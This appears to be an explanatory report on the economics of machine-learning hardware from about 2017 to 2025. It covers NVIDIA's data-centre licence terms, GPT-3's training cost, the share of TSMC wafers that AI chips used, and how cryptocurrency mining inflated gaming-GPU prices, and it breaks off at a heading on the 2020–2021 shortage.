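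Other extras were less useful for machine learning. The V100 could do about 7 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, against 0.355 trillion for the GTX 1080 Ti. Scientists who simulate weather or molecules often need that precision, and NVIDIA had long used it to distinguish its data-center cards from its gaming cards. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* explains that the company artificially limited 64-bit speed on its gaming cards, which did not affect games. Neural networks did not need 64-bit numbers, so companies that trained them could fill servers with gaming cards and lose little.

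NVIDIA responded in late 2017 by changing the licence for its gaming cards' driver, the software a computer needs to make full use of the card. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reported that the new terms banned using the driver in data centres except for blockchain processing, chiefly cryptocurrency mining. A GTX 1080 Ti then cost $699 and a V100 more than $9,000. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet stopped taking new orders for some of its servers with gaming-class cards after hearing from NVIDIA in December 2017, according to a notice quoted on TechPowerUp.

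NVIDIA told The Register that it had never designed its gaming cards to run day and night in crowded racks, and that its data-centre cards came with a three-year warranty, technical support and a guaranteed supply. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because NVIDIA made an exception for mining, which uses cards in the same way. Morris (2018), writing in *Fortune*, suggests that NVIDIA may have been happy to sell gaming cards to miners while a possible bubble lasted, but had a long-term commercial interest in moving AI customers to its expensive chips.

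Economists call this price discrimination, which means selling similar products at different prices to customers willing to pay different amounts. A gamer spends a few hundred dollars on entertainment, while a cloud company earns money from a card every hour. NVIDIA could charge data-centre customers more because they had few alternatives that ran software written for CUDA. The real gap was probably smaller than the list prices suggest. Epoch AI thinks NVIDIA may have set high list prices partly as a starting point for negotiation with its biggest customers.

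The licence probably had little effect on the largest training runs, which already needed the fast connections of data-centre cards. It mainly affected the rental market by stopping cloud companies from offering cheap gaming cards to smaller customers. A technician at a medical research facility, who had alerted The Register to the change, objected that it exposed researchers to possible legal threats. NVIDIA said it did not intend to stop researchers from using gaming cards in projects below data-centre scale. When The Register asked what counted as a data centre, the company loosely described one as typically a larger installation, often in racks of several servers, that many users share.

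### Splitting a million-fold increase

If training compute doubles every six months, it doubles 20 times in ten years:

2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

Over the same ten years, price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years rises 16-fold, and price-performance that doubles every 2.1 years rises 27-fold:

2^(10 / 2.5) = 16 and 2^(10 / 2.1) ≈ 27

Dividing the first result by the other two leaves a factor of 39,000 to 66,000 for everything else. Part of this came from 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores, which the 32-bit trend excludes. Higher utilisation may also have contributed, but plausibly no more than about twofold, since OpenAI assumed 33% for AlexNet and Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine learning.

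| Source of growth over ten years | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic | 16–27 | 4.0–4.8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores | 8–10 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Higher utilisation | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Higher spending, including longer runs | 2,000–8,000 | 11–13 |
| Total: training compute | 1,050,000 | 20 |

Longer runs cost more because a laboratory that uses the same chips for twice as long pays twice the rent or uses up twice as much of their working life. AlexNet trained for five to six days and Gopher for 38, about seven times as long. The rest of the increase in spending would come from a 300- to 1,200-fold increase in the value of the hardware in use at any one time.

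This calculation assumes that laboratories bought cards of average value, but the largest runs moved from gaming cards to much more expensive ones. If a card lasts two years, five and a half days on AlexNet's two GTX 580s cost about $7.50. Epoch AI, also assuming a two-year life, estimates that the cards for GPT-3 cost $1.1 million, about 150,000 times as much. According to Epoch AI's list, training compute rose 660,000-fold, so each dollar bought only about 4.5 times as much computation for GPT-3 as for AlexNet.

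Over the 7.7 years between the two models, the trends would have predicted a much larger gain, 9- to 13-fold in 32-bit price-performance and another 8- to 10-fold from Tensor Cores. But a V100 cost about 20 times as much as a GTX 580 and was only 10 times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic, so without Tensor Cores it would have been worse value. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about 17 of the 19 doublings between AlexNet and GPT-3, rather than the 11 to 13 out of 20 in the table.

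The comparison exaggerates a little, because AlexNet's cards were unusually good value and OpenAI also needed the V100's memory and fast connections. A larger sample gives a result in between. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training 48 systems on NVIDIA GPUs, using the price and top speed of the actual cards, including Tensor Cores. The cost of a training run grew about 2.8-fold a year between 2009 and 2022, or 25,000-fold in ten years, with a wide 90% interval of roughly 2,500-fold to 160,000-fold. When Epoch AI used the 32-bit trend line for all 124 systems in its data, growth was slightly faster, about 3.2-fold a year, but that method is close to repeating the subtraction above for each system.

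### Spending on the largest models

The figures so far cover notable systems of every size, but Cottier and colleagues looked only at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They estimated how much value the hardware lost during each training run and added the cost of electricity. From 2016 to 2023, this total grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Costs estimated from rental prices were about twice as high but grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year. At 2.4-fold a year, the cost of the largest runs would have risen 80-fold in the five years to the end of 2021.

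Epoch AI's 2023 study had found much slower growth in training costs for large models, about 1.6-fold a year from late 2015. But its series began with DeepMind's Go programs, including AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and no later system passed AlphaGo Zero's estimated cost of $1.5 million for about four years. Epoch AI has since cut its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute by a factor of more than a hundred, so the 2.4-fold rate is more credible.

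Spending on training the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI puts the growth in their training compute at about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Dividing 4.2 by 2.4 suggests that a dollar bought 1.75 times as much computation each year as the year before. The 32-bit trend accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, and number formats and utilisation could explain the rest. But Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of the TPUs Google uses to train its models, because Google does not sell them. Without models trained on TPUs, spending grew about threefold a year and the gain per dollar falls to a factor of 1.4, which the 32-bit trend alone would explain.

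The same growth can also be split into physical quantities. According to Epoch AI, each year from 2018 the largest training runs used 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, ran 1.5 times as long, and used chips 1.4 times as fast. Utilisation rose by about 10% a year in the few cases with data. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. Chip speed has a larger share here than price-performance did above because this split leaves out the higher price of faster chips.

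### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI did not publish what GPT-3 cost to train, and estimates range from $0.7 million to $4.6 million. The first and highest is from June 2020, when Li calculated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that the training run would take 355 years on a single V100 and cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price on the market. That is 3.1 million GPU-hours at about $1.48 each, and it implies that each card averaged 28 trillion FLOP/s, or 22% of its peak.

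Epoch AI's estimate of $1.1 million started from the purchase price of the card. At 35% utilisation, a V100 does about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in two years, so GPT-3 used up the equivalent of 114 cards:

(3.14 × 10²³) / (2.76 × 10²¹) ≈ 114

The V100 GPUs cost $1.1 million at roughly $10,000 each. Using the average price-performance of all GPUs instead of the V100's lowers the figure to $0.7 million. Electricity would have added about $167,000.

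Li's figure is 4.2 times as high because Li assumed slower training, which makes the run 1.6 times as long, and used an hourly price 2.7 times as high. Both hourly prices are valid, but they cover different things. Li's is a rental price, which includes the whole server, the building, the power and the cloud company's profit, whereas Epoch AI counted only the card.

Cottier and colleagues included the rest of the hardware. They found that a V100 in a complete server cost 1.69 times as much as the card alone, and they added another 23% for the network between servers, bringing the total to roughly twice the price of the card. They also allowed for experiments and failed attempts, since developing a model takes an estimated 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. They estimated that the hardware used to develop GPT-3 cost $4 million in total. Dividing by 2.2, their middle estimate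 of that ratio, gives about $1.8 million for the final run.

Such estimates may be too low by a factor of two or more. Meta's logbook for training OPT-175B, a model about the same size as GPT-3, recorded 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. For that run, the method based on hardware value gives only $0.7 million, and the one based on rental prices gives $1.5 million. A range of $1 million to $5 million therefore seems reasonable for GPT-3's final run. These figures exclude the researchers' salaries and company shares, which made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

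Buying the cluster that trained GPT-3 would have cost far more than using it for one training run. At $11,458 per card, plus the same allowances for servers and networking, OpenAI's 10,000 V100s would have cost about $240 million, though a customer as large as Microsoft would have paid less. At Li's assumed speed, the training run needed all of them for only 13 days. A laboratory could train GPT-3 for a few million dollars only because another company had already bought the cluster and could spread its cost over years of other work.

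## How much hardware was made, and what share did machine learning use?

In 2020 NVIDIA sold roughly 400,000 to 500,000 data-centre GPUs, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a machine with 10,000. Making a year's worth of these chips took about 0.1% of TSMC's wafers. All the NVIDIA data-centre chips then in use could together have trained GPT-3 in a few hours. But 10,000 GPUs was a large order for the time, worth about 12% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales.

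### Revenue from games and from data centres

NVIDIA's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2020 is roughly calendar 2019. The table uses NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* and the equivalent documents for fiscal 2018, 2020 and 2022, each of which covers two years.

| Fiscal year | Year ending | Gaming ($ million) | Data centre ($ million) | Data centre as share of all NVIDIA revenue |
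|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Jan 2016 | 2,818 | 339 | 7% |
| 2017 | Jan 2017 | 4,060 | 830 | 12% |
| 2018 | Jan 2018 | 5,513 | 1,932 | 20% |
| 2019 | Jan 2019 | 6,246 | 2,932 | 25% |
| 2020 | Jan 2020 | 5,518 | 2,983 | 27% |
| 2021 | Jan 2021 | 7,759 | 6,696 | 40% |
| 2022 | Jan 2022 | 12,462 | 10,613 | 39% |

Data-centre revenue grew 31-fold in six years while gaming revenue grew 4.4-fold, but gaming revenue was still higher in each of those years. In the quarter to January 2022 the two were almost equal, at $3.42 billion for gaming and $3.26 billion for data centres.

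NVIDIA's data-centre revenue had briefly exceeded its gaming revenue before, first in the quarter to July 2020 (Smith, 2020, *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings*). Data centres brought in $1.75 billion that quarter and gaming $1.65 billion (GfxSpeak, *Nvidia's Q2 FY21 results*). It was also the first quarter to include Mellanox, a network equipment maker that NVIDIA had just bought. Mellanox contributed 14% of NVIDIA's $3.87 billion revenue (NVIDIA, 2020), or about $540 million. Without it, data-centre revenue would have been about $1.2 billion, well below gaming.

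Fiscal 2020 is the exception in the table, with data-centre revenue up only 2%. NVIDIA attributes this to lower sales to "hyperscale" customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies. It started that year with 143 days of unsold stock, though much of it was probably gaming cards. So in 2019, the year before GPT-3, the biggest buyers of data-centre GPUs were cutting back, and the accounts show no sign that NVIDIA was struggling to supply them.

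### What data-centre revenue includes

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue is only a rough guide to spending on machine learning. In fiscal 2018 it included sales of Tesla cards such as the V100, complete computers called DGX, and GRID, which lets one server draw the screens of many office computers. NVIDIA also attributed that year's growth partly to orders for high-performance computing, which is mostly scientific simulation.

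From 2020, NVIDIA's data-centre revenue also included sales of Mellanox's networking equipment. According to a summary of NVIDIA's annual report by Game Industry Library, Mellanox contributed 10% of company revenue in fiscal 2021, which is about $1.7 billion, or a quarter of data-centre revenue. The other $5.0 billion was 69% more than the year before, whereas the published total rose 124%. Some of the networking equipment went into AI clusters, but revenue from it doesn't measure how many chips NVIDIA sold.

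Companies used AI chips both to train models and to run trained models for users, which engineers call inference. NVIDIA attributed its growth in fiscal 2022 to both uses, and named language processing and recommender models, which choose what to show people in online shops and feeds. It did not publish a split between training and inference.

NVIDIA's data-centre total leaves out some machine learning spending. The company counted researchers who trained networks on GeForce cards as gaming customers, along with most cryptocurrency miners, whose purchases it said it could barely measure. Google's TPUs do not appear in NVIDIA's accounts.

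### How much computing power was in use

Epoch AI has estimated the combined speed of all NVIDIA data-centre chips in operation, quarter by quarter. It starts from a list of known AI clusters, with the type and number of chips in each and the date they began work. It multiplies the chips by their prices to calculate the spending on these clusters. That is only about a fifth of the spending implied by NVIDIA's revenue, so Epoch AI scales up each quarter's chips until the spending matches, assuming that the unknown clusters used the same mix of chips. It then multiplies the number of chips by their peak 16-bit speed, excluding chips that have probably failed, based on an assumed average life of five years.

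These totals are sums across the generations of chips. The last two columns show the equivalent number of V100s, at 125 trillion FLOP/s each, and how long the whole stock would have taken to train GPT-3 at 30% utilisation.

| Date | Computing power (FLOP/s) | Equivalent in V100s | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 22,000 | 4.3 days |
| End of 2018 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 210,000 | 11 hours |
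| End of 2019 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 430,000 | 5.4 hours |
| Mid-2020 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 670,000 | 3.5 hours |
| End of 2020 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 million | 2.1 hours |
| End of 2021 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 million | 53 minutes |

Epoch AI's early figures are weak. Its table is effectively empty before 2017, and it dates the first V100-generation chips to the first quarter of that year, before NVIDIA had announced the V100. The total for the end of 2017 also looks too low. The chips in that total would have cost about $570 million at list prices, yet NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $1.9 billion in the year to January 2018 alone. Epoch AI searched systematically only for clusters from 2019 onwards, and for earlier years it tried to find just the 20 largest.

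From 2018 the estimate fits the revenue better. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue over fiscal 2018 to 2020 was $7.8 billion, enough for about 685,000 V100s at $11,458 each. Epoch AI's total for the end of 2019 is lower, at 430,000, which is reasonable because some of the money went on older chips, other equipment and complete servers. Epoch AI used the same revenue to build its estimate, so this comparison tests the arithmetic more than the result.

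Epoch AI also tested the main assumptions behind its late 2024 estimate of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Changing the rate at which chip prices fall, the delay between sale and first use, or the average life of a chip gave totals between 3 and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate also leaves out gaming cards and TPUs, which is its largest gap and is not covered by these tests. Epoch AI thinks TPUs may provide about as much computing power as NVIDIA's chips, so the true total for machine learning hardware could be twice as high.

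### Who owned the largest machines

Total computing power matters less to a laboratory than the size of the largest machine it can use, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large systems from 2019 to 2025, plus some older ones. It includes systems that had suitable chips on one site and were at least 1% as fast as the fastest such machine at the time.

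Companies owned less than 40% of this computing power in 2019, while governments and universities owned about 60%. By 2025 the companies' share had risen to about 80%. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the total and China had about 20%.

The fastest machine in early 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It had 27,648 V100s, used 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. At 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip, its peak speed was 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A footnote in the paper gives ten times that, which must be a misprint because it contradicts the paper's comparison with a later machine. Summit therefore had about 13% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for all NVIDIA data-centre chips at the end of 2018.

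At 30% utilisation, Summit could have trained GPT-3 in three and a half days. Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine with a high peak speed can still train models slowly if its network is inadequate, so Summit might not have reached 30%. The US government had built Summit for many kinds of science, so an AI company could not simply have rented it for a few weeks. Much of the large-scale hardware of 2019 was held by people who wanted it for other purposes.

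From 2019 to 2025, the fastest company machines were also consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, according to a comparison by Pilz and colleagues that assumed 40% utilisation. Developers used some of this spare capacity for experiments before the final run, but the comparison leaves those experiments out.

The ownership figures are uncertain because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the computing power that existed in 2025, and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Companies often don't disclose their supercomputers, while governments usually do, so industry's real share in 2019 was probably above 40%. The rise in industry's share since then is much more certain, because it is large and because missing company machines would tend to make it look smaller.

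### GPT-3 against the stock of chips

To train GPT-3 at 30% utilisation, NVIDIA's mid-2020 stock would have needed:

(3.14 × 10²³) / (0.3 × 8.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 12,500 seconds, or 3.5 hours

Nobody could have done this, because the chips were in thousands of buildings and belonged to many owners who were using them, but the calculation is useful for comparing quantities. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the same stock could have done about 2,500 runs the size of GPT-3. Even if experiments and failed attempts brought the total for GPT-3 to four times the final run, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues give, OpenAI's project used only about 1/600 of a year's capacity. A gap of this kind led the researcher Andy Jones to argue in 2020 that companies could already build far larger models.

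The margin is much smaller if one counts machines instead of hours. OpenAI's 10,000 V100s had a combined peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1.5% of the total for the world's NVIDIA data-centre chips. Most of those chips were already in use, and all of them together would have made only 67 such machines, so no laboratory could have bought a machine 100 times as large in 2020 at any price.

Both numbers are right because a company could train a much larger model either by getting more chips or by using the same ones for longer. OpenAI's machine would have finished training GPT-3 in about ten days at 30% utilisation. A 100-day run on the same machine would have allowed a model with ten times the training compute.

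### GPT-3 against a quarter's sales

Sales show how much hardware a new buyer could have ordered without taking chips from anyone who already had them. Suppose a laboratory had been content to train GPT-3 over a whole year. At 30% utilisation one V100 does 1.18 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the number of cards would have been:

(3.14 × 10²³) / (1.18 × 10²¹) ≈ 266

At $11,458 each, those cards would have cost $3.0 million, or 0.3% of NVIDIA's $968 million in data-centre sales in the quarter to January 2020. Servers and networking would have roughly doubled the cost, to a little over $6 million.

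Few laboratories would wait a year for a result, and finishing a run sooner requires proportionally more cards at once. The 10,000 V100s in OpenAI's machine were worth about $115 million at list price, or 12% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales that quarter. That made it one of the larger orders NVIDIA could have received. Pilz and colleagues found that machines with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019.

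Supply would have begun to matter for a run with 100 times GPT-3's training compute. To finish in 100 days, it would have needed about 97,000 V100s, equal to a seventh of the mid-2020 stock. These would have cost $1.1 billion, more than NVIDIA's data-centre business sold in the quarter. A large technology company could have afforded them, but would have had to order well ahead or spread deliveries over a year or more.

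### From chips to wafers

NVIDIA's sales show what its customers ordered. TSMC could have made many more NVIDIA chips by giving them more of its factory capacity, so the next comparison is with wafers.

A copy of a chip on a wafer is called a die. The V100's die measured 815 square millimetres, about as large as TSMC's equipment could print. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

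dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the V100 on a 300 mm wafer:

70,686 / 815 − 942 / 40.4 ≈ 86.7 − 23.3 ≈ 63

The outermost few millimetres of a wafer are unusable. With the 3 mm margin that Epoch AI assumes in its wafer estimates, the number of V100 dies per wafer falls to 60.

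Some dies do not work. A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin one, and a large die is more likely to contain a flaw than a small one. The share that works is the yield, and manufacturers rarely publish it. Epoch AI uses 50–85% for recent AI chips. NVIDIA improved its odds with the V100 by designing 84 processor blocks into the die and selling cards with 80 switched on, so that a die with a few faulty blocks was still good enough. The number of wafers is then:

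wafers = GPUs / (dies per wafer × yield)

Making 10,000 GPUs therefore takes 10,000 / (63 × 0.8) ≈ 200 wafers at an 80% yield, or 10,000 / (60 × 0.5) ≈ 330 at a 50% yield with the wider margin. TSMC loses a few more dies when it joins them to their memory, but Epoch AI estimates that loss at only 1–5% for the mature version of the process.

TSMC could process roughly 13 million wafers a year at the time, counting smaller wafers by their area, compared with the 17 million or so it gives for 2024. The GPUs in OpenAI's machine therefore took between one in 65,000 and one in 40,000 of a year's wafers, or 8 to 13 minutes of TSMC's output. Training GPT-3 used only part of the machine's life. At 30% utilisation, the run used the equivalent of the full two-year life of about 133 cards, or roughly three to four wafers.

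### All the data-centre GPUs of one year

NVIDIA does not publish how many data-centre GPUs it sells, but the growth of the installed stock gives a rough count. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of installed V100-generation GPUs grew by 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s during 2020. At 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per card, that is about 380,000 cards. A100-generation capacity grew by 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 110,000 cards at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each.

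Those 490,000 cards would have cost $6.0 billion at list prices, but NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2021, excluding Mellanox, was $5.0 billion. That would have covered about 410,000 cards at list prices. Either large customers got discounts, which is likely, or the count is too high.

It is fairer to compare with wafers from the same process node, since a factory equipped for older chips cannot make a V100. TSMC made the V100 on its 12 nm process and the A100 on its 7 nm process. It reports revenue by node, but not wafer counts. In 2020, 16 nm and 12 nm, which it reports together, accounted for about 17% of its wafer revenue, and 7 nm for about a third. Newer wafers cost more, and a 7 nm wafer perhaps three times the average, so 16/12 nm and 7 nm probably each made up a little over a tenth of TSMC's wafers. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 1.3 million wafers a year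 for each.

| GPUs | Number | Wafers | Share of all TSMC wafers | Share of wafers at the same node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100s in OpenAI's machine | 10,000 | 200–330 | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| V100s added in 2020 | 380,000 | 7,600–12,200 | 0.06–0.09% | 0.6–0.9% |
| A100s added in 2020 | 110,000 | 2,200–3,500 | 0.02–0.03% | 0.2–0.3% |
| A100s added in 2021 | 600,000 | 12,000–19,000 | 0.09–0.15% | 0.9–1.5% |

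NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs took about 0.1% of TSMC's wafers in 2020 and around 1% of the wafers at the most relevant node. As estimates of machine learning's share, these figures could be too low by a factor of two or three, because they leave out TPUs and the cheaper cards that NVIDIA sold for inference, which used more silicon per dollar of revenue. But they also include some V100s and A100s that went to scientists who were not doing machine learning. Even if the true shares were three times as high, more than 95% of the capacity at each node would have gone to phones, computers and other products.

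Revenue is a misleading measure of this share, because data-centre GPUs sold for much more per unit of silicon than gaming GPUs did. The data-centre P100 cost eight times as much as the gaming GTX 1080 Ti, but its die was only 1.3 times as large (610 mm² against 471 mm²), so the gaming card contained six times as much silicon per dollar of list price. When NVIDIA's data-centre revenue almost caught up with its gaming revenue in January 2022, its gaming GPUs therefore probably still used several times as much of the world's chipmaking capacity as its data-centre GPUs.

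### Machine learning's share in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that even in 2024, AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon took only about 7.1% of wafers at the 3 nm and 5 nm generations, rising to about 10% in 2025. NVIDIA's AI chips alone took 5.4% in 2024 and 7.4% in 2025. The true shares for AI were slightly higher, because the estimates exclude smaller AI chip designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

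A separate Epoch AI analysis gives 12% for 2025, but both this and the 10% estimate work out at roughly 400,000 wafers for AI. The 12% estimate assumes that wafers leave the factory about four months before the finished chips are sold, so it compares chips sold in 2025 with an earlier and smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The 10% estimate implies a supply of about 3.8 million.

NVIDIA alone accounted for 7.4% of 3.8 million wafers, or about 280,000, compared with 10,000 to 16,000 for its V100s and A100s in 2020. In 2024, the four companies' 7.1% share came to about 180,000 wafers, or 1% of TSMC's total capacity. AI's share of all wafers and its share at the relevant nodes both grew very roughly tenfold between 2020 and 2024, though the earlier figures leave out TPUs.

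NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, of which $89.0 billion (93%) came from data centres. Yet according to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory ran short in 2024 and 2025. The four designers took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025 and close to 90% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. In the two quarters from October 2024 to March 2025 they used 98–99% of the packaging available. The V100 and A100 also needed both, and few other products did. Machine learning's share of packaging and memory before 2022 must therefore have been far higher than its share of wafers. A laboratory that wanted a hundred times as many GPUs in 2020 would probably have run short of packaging and memory long before TSMC ran out of wafers.

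## Did cryptocurrency mining and the 2020–2021 chip shortage slow AI research?

Gaming graphics cards ran short in 2017–2018 and again from late 2020, and many sold for about twice their list price or more. Cryptocurrency miners caused much of the first shortage and part of the second. Both shortages probably slowed students, universities and small companies that trained networks on gaming cards. There is little sign that either held back the largest models, whose developers used data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs.

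### Why miners bought gaming cards

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency. A network of computers records its transactions in a shared ledger called a blockchain, and miners compete to add the next batch. A miner's computer combines the batch with a trial number and puts the result through a hash function, a formula whose output is practically impossible to predict. If the output is low enough, the miner earns new coins; otherwise, the computer tries another number. A miner's income therefore depends on how many attempts the hardware can make per second.

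Bitcoin's hash function is a fixed sequence of simple operations that needs almost no memory, so companies could fit many copies of its circuit on one chip. From 2013, these dedicated chips made GPUs uncompetitive for mining Bitcoin. Ethereum, a network launched in 2015 whose currency is called ether, used a hash function designed to prevent this. Computing each hash required reading 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes. Speed depended mainly on how fast the hardware could read its memory, so a dedicated chip would have needed much the same memory as a graphics card.

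NVIDIA's GTX 1060, a mid-range gaming card with a list price of $249, could read 192 gigabytes per second. Its maximum speed at mining Ethereum was therefore:

(192 × 10⁹) / 8,192 ≈ 23 million attempts per second

The V100 data-centre GPU could read its memory 4.7 times as fast but cost about 46 times as much. Miners had no reason to buy it at that price, so they competed with AI researchers mainly for gaming cards.

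### How many cards did miners buy in 2017 and 2018?

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics card sales, estimated that miners bought over 3 million cards in 2017 for about $776 million, according to PC Gamer's *Cryptocurrency miners bought 3 million graphics cards worth $776 million in 2017* (2018). That is about $259 per card. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, gained most from these sales.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later examined NVIDIA's sales in the quarters ending in July and October 2017, when the company's gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier (*In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation*, 2022). Ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, and NVIDIA's sales staff, especially in China, reported that miners were buying gaming cards. NVIDIA could not track which cards went to miners, but its employees' estimates indicated that mining was a significant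 factor in the growth. In announcing the order, the SEC (2022) described the increase as "driven in significant part by cryptomining", but it did not publish an estimate of miners' share. NVIDIA paid a $5.5 million penalty for failing to tell investors about mining's role in the growth, without admitting or denying the findings.

Investors who sued NVIDIA did offer an estimate, which Fletcher (2023), in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, set out for a US appeals court. The investors had hired a consulting firm, Prysm Group, which worked backward from the mining networks:

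1. Prysm measured how much computing power three GPU-mined currencies gained each quarter.
2. It divided the gain by the speed of a GTX 1060, which gave about 16.9 million cards.
3. It assumed that NVIDIA had made 69% of them.
4. It multiplied NVIDIA's cards by the GTX 1060's list price, less 33% for the retailer's share.

Prysm estimated NVIDIA's sales to miners at $1.728 billion from May 2017 to July 2018. NVIDIA had reported only $602 million, all from special mining cards that it launched in May 2017 and counted separately from gaming. By Prysm's estimate, the other $1.126 billion came from ordinary gaming cards.

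The table compares Prysm's estimates with NVIDIA's gaming revenue. The last column gives the highest share that any financial analyst estimated at the time, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). Many analysts gave much lower figures.

| Quarter ending | Gaming revenue ($ million) | Gaming cards sold to miners, Prysm ($ million) | Miners' share, Prysm | Miners' share, highest analyst estimate |
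|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 1,186 | 199 | 17% | 12.6% |
| October 2017 | 1,561 | 229 | 15% | 19.2% |
| January 2018 | 1,739 | 466 | 27% | 25.3% |
| April and July 2018 together | 3,528 | 232 | 7% | 20.7%, then 15.8% |

In the opinion, Fletcher also wrote that miners accounted for about half of gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2017. This must be a mistake, because Prysm's $199 million is about half of the roughly $405 million *growth* in gaming revenue over the year before.

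Prysm put NVIDIA's sales to miners at $1.19 billion in the nine months to January 2018, well above the $776 million that Jon Peddie Research gave for all brands in 2017. Prysm may have counted too many sales, since its method treats every increase in mining power as new cards. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in 2018 that many gamers could mine at night on cards they used for games. Prysm also took NVIDIA's 69% share from two quarters before the boom, although, according to Jon Peddie Research, AMD gained most from mining.

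The investment bank RBC, which had no connection with the lawsuit, estimated NVIDIA's mining sales at $1.95 billion over 18 months. The appeals court had to accept plausible claims as true at that stage, so its ruling did not determine how large those sales were. In November 2026, NVIDIA agreed to pay $290 million to settle the lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing (Borja, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*).

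Miners therefore probably bought roughly 5% to 25% of NVIDIA's gaming cards by value, depending on the quarter. A former NVIDIA account manager in China, whom Fletcher cites, recalled mining companies ordering 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time, five to ten times the number of GPUs in OpenAI's machine for GPT-3.

### Retail prices and the unsold stock of late 2018

Card makers could not respond quickly to the extra demand. They had to plan each quarter's output in advance, and normally cut it slightly at the end of the year, according to *Cryptomining Inflated Prices Affect Q4 2017 Discrete Graphics Card Shipments* (Oh, 2018). Memory was also in short supply. Shipments of desktop graphics cards fell 4.6% in the last quarter of 2017, a normal seasonal drop, just as mining demand surged.

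Retail GPU prices rose sharply. The GTX 1070 figures come from Electronics360's *Cryptocurrency Boom is Driving GPU Prices Sky-high* (2018), the GTX 1080 figures from Kotaku, and the higher prices for the GTX 1080 Ti from the server hardware site ServeTheHome (2018).

| Card | List or normal price | Price in early 2018 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1070 | $380 | Nearly $800 | 2.1 |
| GTX 1080 | $550 | Over $1,000 | 1.8 or more |
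| GTX 1080 Ti | $699 | $1,200, sometimes $1,500 | 1.7–2.1 |

These prices are a poor guide to what NVIDIA earned, since third-party sellers took much of the increase. NVIDIA limited online orders, and the American chain Micro Center sold to gamers at list price but charged miners more, according to Computerworld's *Bitcoin mining leads an unexpected GPU gold rush*.

At $1,200, a GTX 1080 Ti gave researchers 9.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar instead of 16 billion. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the higher price cancels about two years of progress for as long as it lasts.

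The price of ether fell during 2018, and in August NVIDIA told investors to expect no further sales to miners. Its inventory had grown from $797 million to $1.09 billion in one quarter, partly because it was preparing to launch new cards. In November it disclosed that distributors still held too many mid-range gaming cards. The excess would take at least 12 weeks to sell and reduce NVIDIA's revenue by about $600 million. The company also took a $57 million charge for older chips and components, and its share price fell 28.5% in two trading days.

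Deep learning researchers noticed the surplus. In an August 2018 comment under his *Deep Learning Hardware Limbo* (2017), Dettmers, who wrote widely read advice on buying GPUs, mentioned rumours that NVIDIA had made far too many cards because of mining. Hackster's *Why Graphics Cards Became Expensive, and Are About to Get Much Cheaper* recommended second-hand mining cards for deep learning. Gamers did not want many of these cards because they lacked screen connectors, which neural networks do not need. Students who could wait a year may have recovered part of what the boom had cost them.

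### Mining, the pandemic and missing parts, 2020–2021

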